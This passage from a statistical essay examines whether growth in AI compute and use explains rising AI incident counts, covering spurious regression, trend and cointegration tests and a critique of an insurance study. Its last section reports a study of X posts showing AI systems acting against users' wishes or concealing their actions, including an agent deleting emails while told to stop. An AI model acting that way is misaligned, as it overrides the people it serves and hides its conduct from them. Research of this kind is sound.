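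β_C is the direct effect of compute, through risk per use. β_N × γ is the part that runs through use. Take some invented values: γ = 0.5, β_N = 1 and β_C = −0.2. Doubling compute then raises use by 41% and lowers risk per use by 13%, so incidents rise by 23%. The total elasticity is −0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.3.

A regression that controls for use in effect compares periods with equal use and different compute. With enough good data, it would estimate the direct effect of compute as −0.2, which suggests that compute prevents incidents. A regression that leaves out use would estimate the total effect as 0.3, which suggests that compute causes them. Both estimates are correct, but they measure different effects. A legislator considering a limit on training runs needs the total effect, because the limit would also slow the growth in use. A regulator who wants to know whether larger models are more dangerous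 each time someone uses them needs the direct effect.

Compute and deployment are partly inseparable as causes of incidents. If a more capable model attracts new users and one of them is harmed, the incident required both the compute that improved the model and the new use, so no statistical method can divide it between the two.

Including use in the regression is the right way to estimate the direct effect of compute, but the estimate can still be wrong if, for example, the measure of use is incomplete. Suppose users have tripled and messages per user have doubled, so use has grown sixfold, but the analyst has only the number of users. The regression will then tend to attribute the effect of the unmeasured doubling to compute, which also rises every year.

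Unmeasured factors that affect both use and risk can also bias the regression. Suppose use was the same in two years although compute was higher in the later one. Something else must have held use down in the later year, perhaps the lack of a popular new image generator. If image generators carry more risk than other products, the later year would have fewer incidents for that reason, and the regression would wrongly attribute the reduction to compute. An analyst can avoid this error only by measuring those factors.

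### Comparing incidents with use

In a July 2026 report on AI insurance, Trout and colleagues compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use, seeking an equivalent of road deaths per vehicle-mile. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis. According to Fortune (2025), the company is building an insurance, audit and certification business for AI agents. It therefore has an interest in the answer, though not clearly in one direction, because it needs clients to think AI is dangerous enough to need insurance but still safe enough to insure.

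The study's incident index combines four series, each measured relative to its 2023 value:

- AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI
- OpenAI's content moderation figures, including user notices under the EU's Digital Services Act and reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children
- Anthropic's account bans and its reports to the same centre
- lawsuits over generative or frontier AI, of which 173 were filed from 2023 to 2025

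The use index combines Gemini's monthly users, ChatGPT's weekly users, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by all providers, and business spending on model access. Spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the use index 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. If these indices are right, growth in use more than accounts for growth in incidents, and other factors more than offset any increase in risk per use from more capable models.

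But dividing reported incidents by use gives λ × p, not λ alone. A fall of 80% could come entirely from lower risk per use or worse reporting, or from a fall of about 55% in each. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting to the AIID has grown as AI has become routine, which would mean that some of the decline comes from p. They also think that people have learned where AI works reliably, which would lower λ even if the technology had not improved.

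To see whether any one source drove the result, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each series, and then each pair of series. It fell in 44 of the 45 combinations. With a single series removed, the 2025 ratio ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of its 2023 level. The ratio rose sharply when they removed both the AIID and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own figures, because the incident index then rose 145.8-fold. They attribute this largely to missing data for 2023, which is plausible. But the 45 combinations reuse the same nine series, so they are far from 45 independent tests. If journalists and courts both failed to keep up with the growth in use, the ratio would fall in most of these combinations even if risk stayed constant.

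The missing data also affect the main result. Anthropic published no figure for account bans in 2023 and made no reports to the centre that year, so its series has no usable starting value. The indices also do not quite match their description as simple averages. Removing one series from a simple average of four can raise it by at most a third, from 3.77 to 5.03, but the incident index without the AIID is 5.94. The set of series in the average, or their base, probably changes between years.

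A simple average of growth multiples gives most weight to whichever measure grew fastest. If users tripled and tokens grew a hundredfold, it would put the growth in use at 51.5-fold. The geometric mean would put it at 17.3-fold, and it suits a regression in logarithms because it averages the logarithms.

The incident index also mixes events that have little in common. The lawsuits include copyright claims over training data, which depend on how developers built a model, not on how much people use it. Account bans may record harm that a company prevented. Moderation figures depend on how hard a company looks for violations, so better detection raises them even if users behave as before.

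The comparison with the fewest mismatches uses OpenAI's figures for both moderation and ChatGPT messages. Between 2024 and 2025, the moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. Harm per message may have fallen further if better detection raised the moderation figures. At the other extreme, dividing AIID incidents by business spending gives a fall of 91% over two years, but most of the incidents in the index happened to consumers, and the spending figures exclude consumer use.

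Even with a single incident series, the size of the decline in incidents per unit of use depends on the unit. The whole AIID count rose 55% in 2025. Reported incidents fell by about half per user, given a tripling of users, by 73% per message, given 5.8 times as many messages, and by 84% per token, given ten times as many tokens. The periods overlap but do not match. All three calculations assume that incidents should rise in proportion to use, and this assumption about β_N needs its own evidence.

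The study has three annual data points, which give only two year-to-year changes. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to establish a trend statistically and that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also argue that the worst incidents have become more costly, from an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. The ratio would not reflect that change, because it weights every incident in a series equally.

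## Why two growing series look related when they are not

From 2023 to 2025 the AIID's count grew by more than half each year, and nearly every measure of compute and use grew as well. Regressing incidents on any of these measures would show a close relationship, but the relationship would be just as close for a series unrelated to AI that grew steadily over the same years. Statisticians call it a spurious regression when series with no causal link show a strong statistical relationship because both drift or trend.

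Explanations of the rise in incidents often rely on two things growing at the same time. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the increase in 2025 to "a broader presence of these systems". Williams and Scurrell present the AIID counts alongside the security company CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% yearly rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI. These explanations may be right, but the parallel growth is weak evidence for them because so much else grew too.

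Spurious correlation affects both series that wander without a fixed direction and series that grow at a steady rate. AI incidents, compute and use are closer to steady growth. But statisticians first found the problem in wandering series, which show most clearly why ordinary significance tests fail and why a longer record does not make them reliable.

### Random walks

Toss a coin every month, add 1 for heads and subtract 1 for tails. The running total is a random walk:

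x_t = x_{t−1} + u_t

where x_t is the total in month t and u_t is that month's random step, which averages zero. After T steps, the standard deviation of the total is √T times that of a single step. Its spread keeps growing, which makes the series non-stationary. Each total also contains all the earlier steps, so high values tend to follow high values, and any short stretch of the series usually slopes up or down. Two unrelated stretches will look positively correlated if they slope the same way and negatively correlated if they do not.

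Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, reported a correlation of 0.9512 between the death rate in England and the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell over the 46 years from 1866 to 1911. If the years were independent and the true correlation were zero, the standard error would be 1/√46, or about 0.147. The observed correlation is 6.45 times that, so the odds against getting it by chance would be many millions to one. Yule still thought it was "simply a fluke". The formula for the standard error assumes that one year's value doesn't help predict the next, but both series fell more or less continuously.

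He checked this by experiment. He numbered 300 cardboard wads made for shotgun cartridges, drew ten from a bag one at a time (putting each back), and added up the numbers as he went. This gave a random walk of ten values. He paired it with another and worked out the correlation, then repeated the whole procedure 600 times. He also calculated 600 correlations each for series of purely random values and for series whose changes are themselves correlated, so that a rise tends to follow a rise. None of the pairs had any real connection. His tables give these results:

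| Independent series of ten values | Correlations beyond ±0.6 | Correlations beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 6% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 32% | 3% |
| Series with correlated changes | 78% | 37% |

For random values and for correlated changes, Yule reused the same sets of ten in different pairs, so those percentages are less precise than 600 separate trials would make them. With ten independent values, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.63 only 5% of the time, so a correlation that large counts as significant at the 5% level. About 28% of Yule's random walks passed that test. Series in which rises follow rises passed it far more often, and these look much more like counts of AI incidents or users.

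Half a century later, Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. Analysts usually call a slope significant at the 5% level if its t-statistic, the estimated slope divided by its standard error, lies beyond about ±2. The slopes for 77 of the 100 pairs met that test. The average size of the t-statistic was 4.5, while the theory for independent observations predicts 0.8. The usual standard errors were therefore too small by a factor of about 5.6, and Granger and Newbold calculated that a t-statistic would have to reach 11.2, instead of 2, to be significant.

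They found false relationships more often when they added covariates. When they regressed a random walk on three others, all unrelated to it, a test of the whole regression wrongly found a relationship 93% of the time. With five covariates, the rate was 96%. A regression of incidents on compute, use and media attention also has three covariates.

Their most telling case came from published work by the economist D. K. Sheppard, who regressed UK consumption on the money stock and a measure of expenditure for 1947 to 1962, a record about as short as the AIID's. The corrected R², the share of variation that a regression accounts for, adjusted for the number of covariates, was 0.99. When he used yearly changes instead of levels, it was −0.03, so the covariates accounted for none of the variation.

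### Why more data makes it worse

In most of statistics, a false result fades as data accumulate. With random walks it becomes more convincing. Peter Phillips, an econometrician, proved this in 1986, and Ventosa-Santaulària (2009), in *Spurious Regression*, sets out a simple version of the proof. It starts from the usual formula for a regression slope:

slope = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

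Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two series, and Σ is the sum over all T periods. Only the rough size of each part matters for the argument.

1. A random walk of T steps typically strays about √T from its average, so each product in the numerator has a size of about T.
2. The products do not cancel, because each series stays above or below its average for long stretches. A sum of T products therefore has a size of about T². The denominator is also about T², so the slope does not shrink towards zero as the series gets longer. It remains a random number.
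3. The residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line, wander too and have a size of about √T. The standard error is the size of the residuals divided by the square root of the denominator, or √T / T, which is 1/√T.
4. Dividing a slope that does not shrink by a standard error of about 1/√T gives a t-statistic of about √T.

With independent observations, the products in the numerator mostly cancel. As the series gets longer, the slope then shrinks as fast as its standard error, so the t-statistic stays at its normal size.

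In Ventosa-Santaulària's simulations, 68% of pairs of unrelated random walks passed as significantly related with 50 values, 76% with 100, 83% with 200 and 90% with 500. Using standard errors that allow for dependence between neighbouring values lowered the rate to 57% with 50 values and 77% with 500, still far above 5%. For a series of fourteen values, the length of the yearly AIID record, the rate with ordinary standard errors would fall between Yule's 28% and the 68% found with 50 values.

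The correlation coefficient has the same defect. According to *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021), Phillips showed that for random walks it never settles on a single value and its distribution stays spread over the whole range from −1 to 1. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) explains that distance correlation, which can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones, also takes substantial values for independent random walks. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) covers rank correlations, which use only the order of the values. These are especially unhelpful for growing series, because any two series that rise every year have the same order and so a rank correlation of exactly 1.

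Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found that unrelated series can also look related when, unlike random walks, they always return to a fixed average but do so slowly. In simulations for *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, Wu, You and Zou (2016) found a significant relationship in 44% of such pairs when each value kept 90% of the previous value's distance from the average.

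### Steady growth

Random walks mislead often, but steadily growing series mislead almost every time. Suppose that reported incidents R and compute C both grow at constant rates, so that their logarithms rise in straight lines:

log R_t = r + g_R × t

log C_t = c + g_C × t

Here t is the year, r and c are starting values, and g_R and g_C are yearly growth rates in logarithms. Nothing in these equations connects R with C. But the second can be solved for t, which gives t = (log C_t − c) / g_C. Substituting this into the first gives

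log R_t = (r − c × g_R / g_C) + (g_R / g_C) × log C_t

This is an exact straight line, so regressing log R on log C gives a slope of g_R / g_C and an R² of 1, whether compute causes all of the incidents or none of them.

The natural logarithm of the AIID count grew by 0.444 a year between 2023 and 2025. Over the same two years, the use index compiled by Trout and colleagues rose 19.26-fold, or log(19.26) / 2 = 1.479 a year, and business spending on model access rose 25-fold, or 1.609 a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, also 1.609, and that the computing power of newly sold chips currently grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.916. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an invented chain of cafés with 4 branches in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

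| Covariate | Yearly growth | In logarithms (g_C) | Slope (0.444 / g_C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly sold computing power | 2.5× | 0.916 | 0.48 |
| Use index | 4.4× | 1.479 | 0.30 |
| Business spending | 5× | 1.609 | 0.28 |
| Training compute | 5× | 1.609 | 0.28 |
| Cafés (invented) | 5× | 1.609 | 0.28 |

The slope for the use index shows only that the logarithm of reported incidents rose 0.30 times as much as the logarithm of use. Interpreted as an elasticity, it would mean that doubling use raises reported incidents by 23%. An analyst can get almost any elasticity between 0.28 and 0.48 by choosing among these measures, and the café numbers work exactly as well as training compute. Regressing the logarithms of the three AIID counts on those of the café numbers gives an R² of 0.99998 and a p-value of 0.003. The p-value is this low with only three data points because incidents grew at almost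 the same rate in both years.

Real series deviate from their trends, but this does little to help. For independent deviations, R² is roughly

R² ≈ [g_R²V / (g_R²V + σ_R²)] × [g_C²V / (g_C²V + σ_C²)]

where σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the two series around their trends, and V is the variance of the time values, (T² − 1) / 12 for T years. Take fourteen years, so that V is 16.25. Suppose that incidents grow by 0.3 a year with deviations of 0.3, and that the covariate grows by 1.6 a year with deviations of 0.5. Then R² is about 0.942 × 0.994, or 0.94. After thirty years it would be 0.99. As V grows, the deviations matter less and less, R² approaches 1 and the slope approaches g_R / g_C.

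The t-statistic is even more revealing. If the covariate keeps exactly to its trend, then

t-statistic ≈ g_R × √(T(T² − 1) / 12) / σ_R

The covariate's growth rate cancels out of the t-statistic, so in the fourteen-year example the t-statistic is about 15 for any covariate that grows steadily at any rate. It measures only how clearly incidents have risen. Doubling the length of the record multiplies the t-statistic by about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for random walks.

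Wu and colleagues simulated pairs of independent series with the same upward trend. Each series had 50 values, a trend of 0.2 per period and random shocks with a standard deviation of 1. Between 98% and 100% of the pairs showed a relationship that was significant at the 5% level. The rate fell to between 4% and 7% when the regression included the trend and allowed for dependence between neighbouring values.

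It is easy to mistake two running totals for related series, because both can only rise. In an example Ventosa-Santaulària describes, the economists Charles Plosser and William Schwert regressed the logarithm of national income on the logarithm of the cumulative number of sunspots and got an R² of 0.82. The AIID's latest incident number is also a running total, and plotting it against cumulative chip sales or the number of models ever released would produce a similarly good fit.

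Phillips later objected to the word "spurious", arguing in *Spurious Regression Unmasked* that trending series can have a valid regression relationship even when they are independent of each other. This is fair if the regression is used only as a description. The formula "incidents are proportional to the number of cafés to the power of 0.28" describes 2023 to 2025 almost perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude that closing cafés would prevent incidents. The formula also holds only while both growth rates stay constant. If the number of cafés only doubled next year while incidents grew as before, the slope for that year would be 0.64.

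A change in growth rates is therefore more informative than a long run of steady growth. If growth in compute slowed sharply, a slowdown in incidents soon afterwards would be some evidence of a link, while unchanged growth in incidents would be evidence against a close one. The AIID count has so far been of little use for this comparison because it grew at almost the same rate in 2024 and 2025.

### Poisson and Bayesian regressions

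Most research on spurious regression concerns ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line. Incident counts should be modeled with a Poisson or negative binomial distribution, and analysts may prefer to fit the model by Bayesian methods. These are good choices for other reasons, but they don't address spurious regression because they change only the assumptions about random variation and leave those about trends as they were.

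A Poisson regression of the three AIID counts on the number of cafés gives an elasticity of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.33. A Bayesian analysis with a nearly flat prior gives a posterior centred on 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the same 95% interval, and a practically zero probability that the elasticity is negative. A negative binomial model, again with an illustrative k of 20, widens the interval to between 0.07 and 0.48, which still excludes zero.

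The reason is in the model itself:

log E[R] = α + β log C

α is constant, so the expected count can change only if C changes. The counts plainly rise, and β is the only coefficient that can make the model's expected counts rise with them. The fit therefore has to set β close to g_R / g_C. A different probability distribution for the counts affects how far they may stray from the expected values. It does not give the model another way to account for growth.

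This is also why a small p-value means so little here. The test's null hypothesis is that β is zero, which in this model implies that the expected number of incidents stayed the same from 2023 to 2025. Rejecting it shows that incidents rose, but not that cafés or compute had anything to do with the rise.

The posterior interval has the same limitation. It contains the values of β that are credible if the model is right, and the model assumes that only the covariate changed the expected count. The interval leaves out the uncertainty about that assumption, which is by far the largest in the analysis. If training compute grew exactly fivefold in both years, substituting it for the cafés would change only α. The likelihood for each value of β would be the same, and so would the posterior.

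Larger counts make the false precision worse. If a database as large as the OECD's AIM showed the same growth, the Poisson interval for cafés would shrink from 0.22–0.33 to 0.26–0.29. The data would include eleven times as many incidents but would still cover only three years and one trend.

Bayesian methods can represent the missing uncertainty only if the analyst includes it in the model, for example by letting α drift over time independently of the covariate. The interval for β then becomes much wider, because the data cannot show how much of the growth comes from the covariate and how much from the drift.

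### Coincidence and common causes

Two series that don't affect each other can rise together by coincidence or because something else drives both. Yule imagined an enthusiast who attributed the decline of both church weddings and mortality to the progress of science. Yule himself thought the correlation was meaningless and would have disappeared in a much longer record. If the enthusiast had been right, the correlation would have lasted as long as science kept affecting both.

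Investment is an obvious candidate for a common cause of growth in compute and use. Epoch AI found that most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from increased spending. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Investment can also pay for free versions, advertising and sales staff, which bring in users without a larger model.

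Suppose, as a simplification, that investment I drives both and that compute has no effect on use or on risk:

log C = a + δ log I

log N = b + η log I

Here a and b are constants, δ (delta) is the elasticity of compute with respect to investment, and η (eta) is that of use. If reported incidents are proportional to use, a regression of log R on log C gives a slope of η / δ. For example, if doubling investment quadruples compute (δ = 2) and doubles use (η = 1), the slope is 0.5. A law that halved compute but left investment and use unchanged would prevent no incidents, even though a causal reading of the slope implies a 29% reduction.

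As long as investment drives both series, compute will still help to predict incidents, and an insurer might reasonably include it in a model of future claims. A coincidental correlation is no use for prediction because there is no reason for it to continue. Neither kind of correlation would justify limiting compute to reduce incidents.

The actual relationships are more complicated, because better models also attract users, and revenue from users helps pay for compute. Pure coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain why compute, use and incidents have risen together. It is harder to tell how much of the slope reflects an effect of compute and how much reflects investment or demand.

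Media attention similarly complicates the link between use and incidents. Trout and colleagues warn that when AI attracts more attention, people report more incidents, which creates "a spurious positive correlation with usage growth", though they expect growing under-reporting to more than offset this effect. The correlation is misleading only if it is read as a measure of harm. A popular product attracts both users and journalists, and use may itself draw attention, so the correlation between use and reported incidents could be stable for years even if AI caused no additional harm.

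Departures from trend distinguish coincidence from a common cause. If two series happen to grow at the same time, a year of unusually fast growth in one will be an ordinary year for the other. If investment drives both, both will rise above their trends in an investment boom and fall below them in a slump. Comparing yearly changes, as Granger and Newbold recommended, or testing for cointegration (a stable long-run relationship between drifting series) can therefore expose many coincidences. But two series with a common cause can pass both tests. To rule out a common cause, an analyst would have to measure investment too, or find an event that changed compute without changing investment or use.

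## Testing whether a link survives once the trend is removed

If compute or use drives reported incidents, incidents should grow unusually fast in years when compute or use does, perhaps after a delay. Economists have several tests for such links, and an analyst can run them in order because the later ones address some weaknesses of the earlier ones.

The main difficulty is that the AIID's record has only fourteen yearly values. With 10 to 15 values, all these tests have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They therefore usually fail to reject the null hypothesis, which for some tests is that the regression has no fault and for others is that there is no link. An analyst who treats every failure to reject as evidence that the null is true could conclude both that the regression is sound and that the link it shows does not exist.

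### Patterns in the residuals

The quickest check is to regress log R on log C and plot the residuals in order of time. If they stay above zero for several years and then below it for several more, they are autocorrelated, meaning that one year's residual helps predict the next. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures this:

d = Σ(e_t − e_{t−1})² / Σe_t² ≈ 2(1 − r)

Here e_t is the residual in year t and r is the correlation between neighbouring residuals. A d of 2 means no autocorrelation, and a d near 0 means strong positive autocorrelation. Granger and Newbold saw a high R² with a low d as the typical sign of a spurious regression.

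With fourteen values and one covariate, a Durbin-Watson statistic below about 1.05 indicates positive autocorrelation at the 5% level, one above 1.35 does not, and anything in between is inconclusive. With three covariates, the inconclusive range runs from 0.77 to 1.78, which corresponds to residual autocorrelation of about 0.6 down to 0.1. A regression on compute, use and media attention can therefore have quite strong autocorrelation that the test doesn't detect.

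A low d means that the usual standard errors are too small, so the evidence for a link is weaker than it looks. It does not rule out a link, because a missing covariate can also leave a pattern in the residuals. A d near 2 does not support a link either. If incidents grow at a steady rate with independent ups and downs, regressing them on the invented café chain leaves only those ups and downs, and d comes out near 2 even though the link is spurious. The check therefore fails for series that grow steadily, though it works for series that wander.

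### Unit roots

It would help to know which kind of growth each series has. A series has a unit root if a shock shifts its level permanently, as in a random walk. It is trend-stationary if shocks fade and the series returns to a fixed trend line. The standard test, by the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, estimates

Δy_t = a + bt + φy_{t−1} + u_t

where y is the logarithm of the series, Δy_t is its change since the year before, a and b are constants, and u_t is a random shock. The coefficient φ (phi) measures the pull back towards the trend. It is 0 if there is a unit root, and −0.5 if half of any deviation disappears within a year.

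Estimates of φ tend to be negative even for a true random walk, so the test uses a stricter threshold than usual. In a record as short as the AIID's, it rejects a unit root only if the estimate divided by its standard error is below about −3.8. If the true φ were −0.5, the standard error with thirteen yearly changes would be around 0.25, and the ratio would typically be between −2 and −3. The test would therefore usually fail to reject a unit root even if deviations halved each year.

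It also assumes a trend without sudden jumps. One lasting jump, such as a change in how editors collect incidents, can make a trend-stationary series look as if it has a unit root. It further assumes that the shocks are about equally large throughout, but the logarithm of a small count varies more by chance than that of a large one. The standard deviation from chance alone is about 0.32 for a count of 10 and 0.05 for a count of 362.

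A unit-root test covers one series at a time, so it can inform us about a link only if we compare the results for both series. If compute drifted without limit while incidents kept returning to a fixed trend line, incidents could not be following compute's drift. With fourteen values, though, the two results may differ only because one narrowly missed the threshold. Some analysts add the KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. On short series both tests often fail to reject, which leaves it unclear whether the series has a unit root.

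### Growth on growth

Regressing growth on growth removes a steady trend and also turns a random walk into a series of independent steps, so it suits either kind of series reasonably well:

Δlog R_t = c + β Δlog C_t + u_t

The constant c is the growth in incidents that would occur if compute stayed the same. It corresponds to a time trend in a regression on levels. If the regression omits c, β again has to account for all the growth, and the café chain's estimated elasticity returns to 0.28.

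The log of the AIID count rose by 0.447 from 2023 to 2024 and by 0.441 from 2024 to 2025. These increases differ by only 0.006, which leaves almost no variation in growth for any covariate to explain. Chance alone would normally produce a larger difference, because its standard deviation is 0.16 for Poisson counts of this size, and clustering would make the standard deviation larger.

Two points are still enough to calculate an elasticity. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period, or by 1.099 and then 1.153 in logarithms. The slope of the line through the two points is −0.006 / 0.054, or −0.12. The line fits perfectly, as any line through two points does, but the slope has a standard error of about 3.0 and a 95% interval from −6.0 to 5.8. Rounding alone could change the sign, because capacity figures given to one decimal place are consistent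 with first-year growth of anywhere from 2.2-fold to 4.3-fold.

The result also depends on when the analyst downloads the incident data. The table shows the result with the later total of 265 for 2024 and the projected 412 for 2025.

| Counts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149, 233, 362 | 0.447 | 0.441 | −0.12 |
| 149, 265, 362 | 0.576 | 0.312 | −4.9 |
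| 149, 265, 412 | 0.576 | 0.441 | −2.5 |

An elasticity of −4.9 implies that doubling OpenAI's capacity cuts incidents by 97%, which is implausible. The estimate changed only because of editors' later additions.

The full fourteen-year record would give thirteen growth rates, an improvement but still too few to test the link reliably. If the true elasticity is 0.3, and both compute growth and the part of incident growth unrelated to compute vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.3, the regression would find a significant link only about 16% of the time. Raising that to 80%, the usual target when researchers plan a study, would take about 90 years of data.

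Errors in the data distort growth rates more than levels. If the AIID missed many incidents in 2022, measured growth is too low that year and too high the next. Errors in the covariate push its estimated elasticity towards zero. In the same example, errors of about 20% in each year's compute figure would roughly halve the estimate, because differencing removes most of the real movement in compute but keeps all of the error.

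The equation also assumes that compute affects incidents within the same year. Adding the previous year's compute growth allows for a delay, but it leaves one fewer observation and adds one more coefficient to estimate.

A β near zero would be evidence against a link if its interval were narrow enough to exclude elasticities large enough to matter in practice. But with the AIID, we should expect an insignificant β whether or not there is a link.

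### A time trend or a drifting level

An analyst can keep the data in levels and add a trend to the count model:

log E[R_t] = α + τt + β log C_t

Here τ (tau) is the yearly growth in incidents from everything other than compute. With the trend in the model, the estimate of β depends only on how compute departs from its own trend. In the invented fourteen-year example, incidents grew by 0.3 a year with deviations of 0.3, and compute grew by 1.6 a year with deviations of 0.5. Adding the trend raises the standard error of β from 0.012 to 0.16, so a true elasticity of 0.3 would be significant about 40% of the time. If β falls to around zero once the trend is added, the original relationship came from the trend alone.

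Removing a straight-line trend accounts for the other causes of growth only if they were equally strong every year. If growth in incident reports sped up after 2022, a straight line leaves a bend in the residuals, and any covariate whose growth sped up at about the same time will fit that bend. Most measures of AI activity would fit it, as would some series unrelated to AI.

A drifting-level model, which statisticians also call a local level model, is more flexible. It replaces the constant α and the trend with a level that moves each year:

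α_t = α_{t−1} + τ + v_t

v_t is a random step with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ_v. If σ_v is zero, this is the straight trend again. If the random steps are much larger than the chance variation in the counts, the model behaves like a regression of growth on growth. The analyst therefore does not have to decide beforehand whether the series has a unit root.

In the example with three AIID counts and the café chain, the Poisson interval for the cafés' elasticity was 0.22 to 0.33 when the level was constant. If the level can drift with no average growth (τ = 0), a σ_v of 0.3 widens the interval to between 0.01 and 0.54. With a σ_v of 0.4, the interval is −0.07 to 0.63, which includes zero. Three counts are too few to determine σ_v, so whether the result is significant depends on the value the analyst chooses.

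If τ is also unknown, the problem is worse because the data determine only the sum τ + 1.609β, where 1.609 is the yearly growth in the logarithm of the number of cafés. That sum has to be about 0.444, so a τ of 0.444 with no effect of cafés fits as well as a τ of zero with an elasticity of 0.28. A longer record helps only to the extent that the covariate's growth rate varies.

### Cointegration and error correction

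Differencing discards any information about the levels of the series. Suppose incidents rise too fast for compute one year and too slowly the next, so that they end up where compute would have put them. A regression of growth on growth could miss this, but a test for cointegration might find it. Two series with unit roots are cointegrated if some combination of them has none, so that

z_t = log R_t − a − β log C_t

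keeps returning to zero even though log R and log C both wander.

In the Engle-Granger test, the analyst estimates a and β by least squares and then runs a unit-root test on the residuals. Least squares chooses β to make the residuals small, which makes them look more stationary than they are, so the threshold has to be stricter than in an ordinary unit-root test. For fourteen values it is about −3.8 with one covariate and about −5 with three. Even cointegrated series are likely to miss this threshold over fourteen years, though a miss would count against a long-run link in a record of several decades.

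Passing the test does not prove a link either. If incidents fluctuate around a steady trend, subtracting 0.28 times the logarithm of the number of cafés removes the trend and leaves stationary residuals. Given enough data, the test is then likely to indicate cointegration. It works as intended only if the series have unit roots, which low-power unit-root tests cannot establish. Allowing for a separate trend avoids the false result with cafés but moves the threshold for one covariate to about −4.5.

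An error-correction model estimates how quickly incidents return to the long-run relationship:

Δlog R_t = c + β_s Δlog C_t − θz_{t−1} + u_t

β_s is the immediate effect of growth in compute, and θ (theta) is the share of last year's gap that closes this year. Take a θ of 0.4 and a year in which incidents are 20% above the level that compute implies, a gap of 0.182 in logarithms. The model then lowers the next year's growth by 0.4 × 0.182, or 0.073. Half of any gap closes in about 1.4 years.

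A θ near zero would count against a long-run link because nothing would be pulling incidents back towards the level that compute implies. Running the model in reverse, with growth in compute as the outcome, would also test whether compute adjusts to incidents. If the gap predicts growth in compute but not growth in incidents, then compute is the series that adjusts. This could happen if heavy use raised incidents first and the revenue from it later paid for more chips.

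The model estimates four coefficients from thirteen yearly changes and assumes that the long-run relationship stays the same. That assumption is doubtful for AI incidents, since the mix of products has changed from vehicles and facial recognition to chatbots and video generators. Monthly data would not help much, because the evidence comes from how often the series drift apart and return, which depends mainly on how many years the record covers.

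### Placebo covariates

All these tests rely on thresholds that assume a particular kind of series. A more direct check is to replace compute with series that cannot cause AI incidents and see how often the same procedure finds a link. Electric bicycle sales or subscriber numbers for an exercise app would work, as long as they trend and fluctuate about as much as compute does.

The analyst should choose the placebos by a fixed rule before seeing any results, then run the same model on each. If 30% of them are significant at the 5% level, the standard errors are far too small. The analyst can also rank compute among the placebos. If 60 out of 200 fit the incident counts at least as well as compute does, the p-value is (60 + 1) / (200 + 1), or 0.30, and compute's good fit is no evidence of a link.

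Chip makers' share prices would be a poor placebo, because the investment boom behind them also raised compute and use. Simulated series avoid this problem and are available in any number, but the analyst has to decide how they behave, including whether they wander or return to a trend. Next year's compute can also serve as a placebo, since it cannot have caused this year's incidents. If it fits as well as this year's compute does, the regression has picked up the trend and not the timing.

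Placebo tests also have low power. With only three AIID counts, dozens of unrelated, steadily growing series would fit as well as a real cause. In a longer record, a covariate that fit better than nearly all the placebos would have more in common with incidents than steady growth, though a common cause could still explain the link.

### A daily series from posts on X

The social network X provides a much denser series. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for screenshots and shared chats in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's wishes or conceal what it was doing. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

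The researchers, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in London, collected 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A language model screened out 94.6% of them as irrelevant. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the remaining 183,420 posts from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence. Of these, 895 scored 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. The table compares the first and last 32 days.

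| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3× |
| Posts that passed the screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7× |
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9× |

Comparing incidents with the two kinds of posts is a sensible check on publicity. If incidents had risen only because people were posting more about AI, or complaining more about it, they should have risen about as much as the posts did, but they rose nearly three times as much as the screened posts.

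Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a Poisson regression to the 152 daily counts. The logarithm of the expected count rose by 0.013 a day, or about 47% a month. When they added the logarithms of both post volumes to the model, the trend fell to 0.008 a day, or about 27% a month, with a p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The counts varied 1.8 times as much as a Poisson model allows, so they refitted the model with a negative binomial distribution, which raised the trend's p-value to 0.006.

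The paper does not state which covariates the refit included. The p-value of 0.006 suggests that the post volumes were still in the model, because the trend without them was so strong that a refit should have given a far smaller p-value. But 0.006 is surprisingly high even for the model with post volumes, since correcting its standard error for a variance ratio of 1.8 should give a p-value of around 0.000004. The software may have fixed the clustering parameter k at 1, the default in a common Python package, when a variance ratio of 1.8 implies a k of about 6. If so, the refit exaggerated the noise, and the trend is clearer than its p-value suggests.

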